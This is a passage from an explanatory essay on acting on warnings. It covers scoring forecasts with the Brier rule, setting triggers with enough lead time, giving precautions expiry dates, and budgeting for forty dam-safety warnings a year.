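These cases show that the problem is real, but they are weaker evidence that protection would solve it, because the sergeant and the unit's head both delivered their warnings and their superiors still didn't believe them. Protection also attracts people who need it for other reasons, such as an employee who is about to be fired for bad work and files a warning to look like a victim. The rule should therefore cover only punishment for the warning, and exclude warnings that the sender knew to be false. A hostile manager can still get around the rule by giving the engineer dull assignments for ten years, and it is very hard to prove that these are punishment.

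### Scoring forecasts

The Israeli analysts' warnings ranged from bare observations to confident predictions of invasion, which made each one easier to dismiss. American intelligence agencies attach percentages to their standard phrases for likelihood, so that "very likely" means a chance of roughly 80%. If a forecast gives a probability and a date, someone can later score it against what happened.

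One common measure is the Brier score, (q − o)², where q is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. It is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters expect their best score if they report what they really believe. Suppose the engineer thinks there is a 30% chance that a gauge will pass a certain level this month. Reporting 30% gives an expected score of

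0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21.

Reporting 60% to get the director's attention would raise the expected penalty to 0.30, and reporting 10% to avoid a fuss would raise it to 0.25. Some other sensible-looking rules would not make the honest report the one with the lowest expected penalty. If the penalty were the distance between q and o, the engineer would expect a penalty of 0.42 for honestly reporting 30% but only 0.30 for reporting 0%.

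Forecasts of rare hazards produce few useful scores, for the same reason that a decade without a dam failure is weak evidence. If one specialist puts a dam's yearly chance of failure at 0.3% and another at 0.1%, and 0.3% is right, the second specialist will still score slightly better in almost every year. With thirty such dams, the authority would wait about eleven years on average for one failure. A forecast about 2050 cannot be scored until then. Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues (2026), in *From trends to optimized forecasts*, insist that a warning cover a fixed period, so that somebody can eventually check it.

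The authority can score the engineer on forecasts of gauge readings and repair costs instead, though someone who predicts those well may be no better at predicting a collapse. Forecasters can also improve their scores by choosing easy questions. For events with a 1% chance, a person who always says zero has an average squared error of 0.0100, while one who correctly says 1% averages 0.0099, so someone who benefits when no alarm is raised could build a good record by denying every danger. All forecasters should have to answer the same questions, including some whose outcomes are really in doubt.

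### Triggers and lead time

A trigger saves time because the argument about what to do takes place beforehand. The capital buffer for banks is partly a trigger of this kind, although its guide isn't binding. For a trigger to be useful, the

lead time must exceed the time to decide plus the time to act.

Suppose the director's board takes a week to decide and the reservoir takes three weeks to empty. One gauge reading typically comes 40 days before a failure, but nine times out of ten no failure follows. A higher reading is followed by a failure half the time, but comes only 24 days before it. The board needs 28 days, so it can't wait for the higher reading. If it agrees now that the higher reading will open the gates automatically, it needs only 21 days and can wait.

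Du Plessis and colleagues study the same trade-off for tipping points, where a slow change pushes a system into an abrupt one. An example is a collapse of the Atlantic currents that carry warm water north. A system close to a tipping point usually recovers more slowly from small disturbances. Researchers can estimate this from regular measurements with

yₙ₊₁ = φyₙ + eₙ,

where yₙ is how far the system is from its normal state at measurement n, and eₙ is a random shock. If φ is 0.5, half of a disturbance remains at the next measurement, and if it is 0.9, nine-tenths remains. The researchers project the trend in the recovery rate over, say, the next 20 to 50 years and give a warning if the projection crosses a chosen threshold.

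A looser threshold catches more real events but gives more false alarms, as with the red and yellow zones for banking crises. Du Plessis and colleagues expect different decision-makers to need different settings. A longer horizon leaves more time to act, but makes it more likely that the trend will change within that time. *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* (Ashwin, Bastiaansen and colleagues, 2025) describes a worse case, in which a slow system tips and sets off a faster one. A warning for the faster system may then come only once the slow one has begun to tip, even if the original pressure has been building for decades.

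A trigger's reliability is also hard to measure. Researchers test these methods on simulations because nobody can check them on future climate tipping events. As with Clarke and Eddy's warners, successes alone are weak evidence of reliability, so Du Plessis and colleagues stress that the tests must include systems that never tipped.

People can disable a trigger without arguing against it, by cutting the monitoring it depends on. After Hamas fired thousands of rockets in 2021, Israel moved its intelligence effort to rockets. Only three people in the division facing Gaza were left to study Hamas's ground forces, so no alarm tied to those forces could have worked well. A trigger should treat a missing reading as a bad one. People who gain from alarm, on the other hand, will prefer a level that ordinary fluctuations often reach. That level is hard to defend if the authority first tests it on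 twenty years of old readings.

In the early hours of 7 October, Israeli intelligence learned that several dozen Hamas members had switched on Israeli SIM cards. Senior officers discussed this by phone, but none of them took it as a sign that an attack was starting. A battalion commander who fought that morning later said that one hour's warning would have been enough to put his troops in position. A rule to deploy them on this sign alone would have required no discussion, though they would have wasted some nights if Hamas had ever used the cards in a drill.

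### Expiry dates

An expiry date ends a precaution unless somebody gives reasons to renew it. Over time, this shifts the burden of proof to those who want to keep the precaution. The engineer needs only reasonable grounds to have the water lowered this year, but needs better ones to keep it low next year. The requirement for a warning label on saccharin might have ended sooner if it had had an expiry date. Grandjean argues that any decision about an environmental hazard should be tentative, and that researchers should then check whether the measure had its intended effect.

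A company can delay producing evidence until an order expires. If the dam's owner holds the borehole records and the order lapses in a year, the owner has a strong incentive to take longer than a year to produce them. The expiry date should therefore be extended by the length of the owner's delay. People who gain from the precaution, such as a contractor paid to monitor the dam, will want renewal to become a formality, so whoever renews the order should have to cite something learned since it was issued or last renewed.

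Reviews should also be able to make a measure stricter, as the members of the Montreal treaty did repeatedly. Grandjean notes that nearly all exposure limits for hazardous substances have fallen over time as evidence of harm at lower levels emerged. If such limits had lapsed by default, people would often have lost protection shortly before scientists showed that they needed more. Decisions to dismiss a warning need a review date for the same reason.

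### Forty warnings a year

Suppose the director's authority receives forty warnings a year, each about a different dam, and has about $7 million a year to deal with them. As in the earlier examples, one warning in twenty is right, a dam with a real weakness has a 1% chance of failing each year, and a flood would cost $1 billion. The authority has two measures:

- The cheap measure is a set of gauges and an evacuation plan. It costs $200,000 a year and prevents a fifth of the loss. If the weakness is real, that is worth $2 million a year, so the measure pays if the chance that the warning is right is above 10%.
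- The costly measure is lowering the reservoir. On the earlier figures, it costs $3 million a year and prevents $7.5 million of expected damage if the weakness is real, so it pays above 40%.

A specialist reads every warning, for $10,000 each, and endorses 80% of those that are right and 10% of those that are wrong. The authority dismisses the rest with a written reply. As before, an endorsed warning has about a 30% chance of being right, which is enough for gauges but not for lowering the water, so the authority drills boreholes for $400,000. Clear results lead to dismissal, unclear ones to the cheap measure, and bad ones to the costly measure. If the boreholes give the results below, the authority can expect these totals over ten years:

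| What happens to the warning | Warnings | Right | Wrong | Chance of being right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissed after reading | 346 | 4 | 342 | 1% |
| Dismissed after a clear test | 29 | 1 | 28 | 3% |
| Cheap measure after an unclear test | 11 | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Costly measure after a bad test | 14 | 12 | 2 | 86% |

In an average year, the authority reads forty warnings, tests five or six, and lowers one or two reservoirs. It responds to one false alarm a year, usually with gauges, and misses one weak dam every two years. Each missed dam has only a 1% chance of failing in a given year, but the risk accumulates if nobody looks at the dam again.

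The boreholes are worth paying for because they add $570,000 to the expected net gain from an endorsed warning and cost $400,000. Without drilling, the authority's best response would be to install gauges, for an expected net gain of about $390,000. Drilling raises that gain to about $960,000 before its own cost. Lowering the water at every endorsed dam without testing would waste $42 million over the ten years.

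Most of the misses happen at the first reading. If another equally good and independent specialist read the 346 rejected warnings, they would find about three of the four real ones but also endorse about 34 wrong ones. Testing every warning they endorsed would cost about $15 million to gain roughly $5 million. On these figures, the authority should accept the misses and reopen a case only when new evidence arrives, such as an independent warning about the same dam.

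The spending averages $7 million a year but varies from year to year. In about one year in six, three or more dams will need the costly measure, so the authority has to be able to carry money over from years when fewer do.

The system is easiest to corrupt through the specialist. Suppose the dam owners get to choose one who endorses only 40% of correct warnings. Misses rise from five to twelve or thirteen out of twenty, but the authority's accounts would look better because it spends less and acts on no more false alarms than before. To catch this, the authority can slip in old cases about dams that turned out to be weak or sound among the new warnings, and count how many the specialist gets right.
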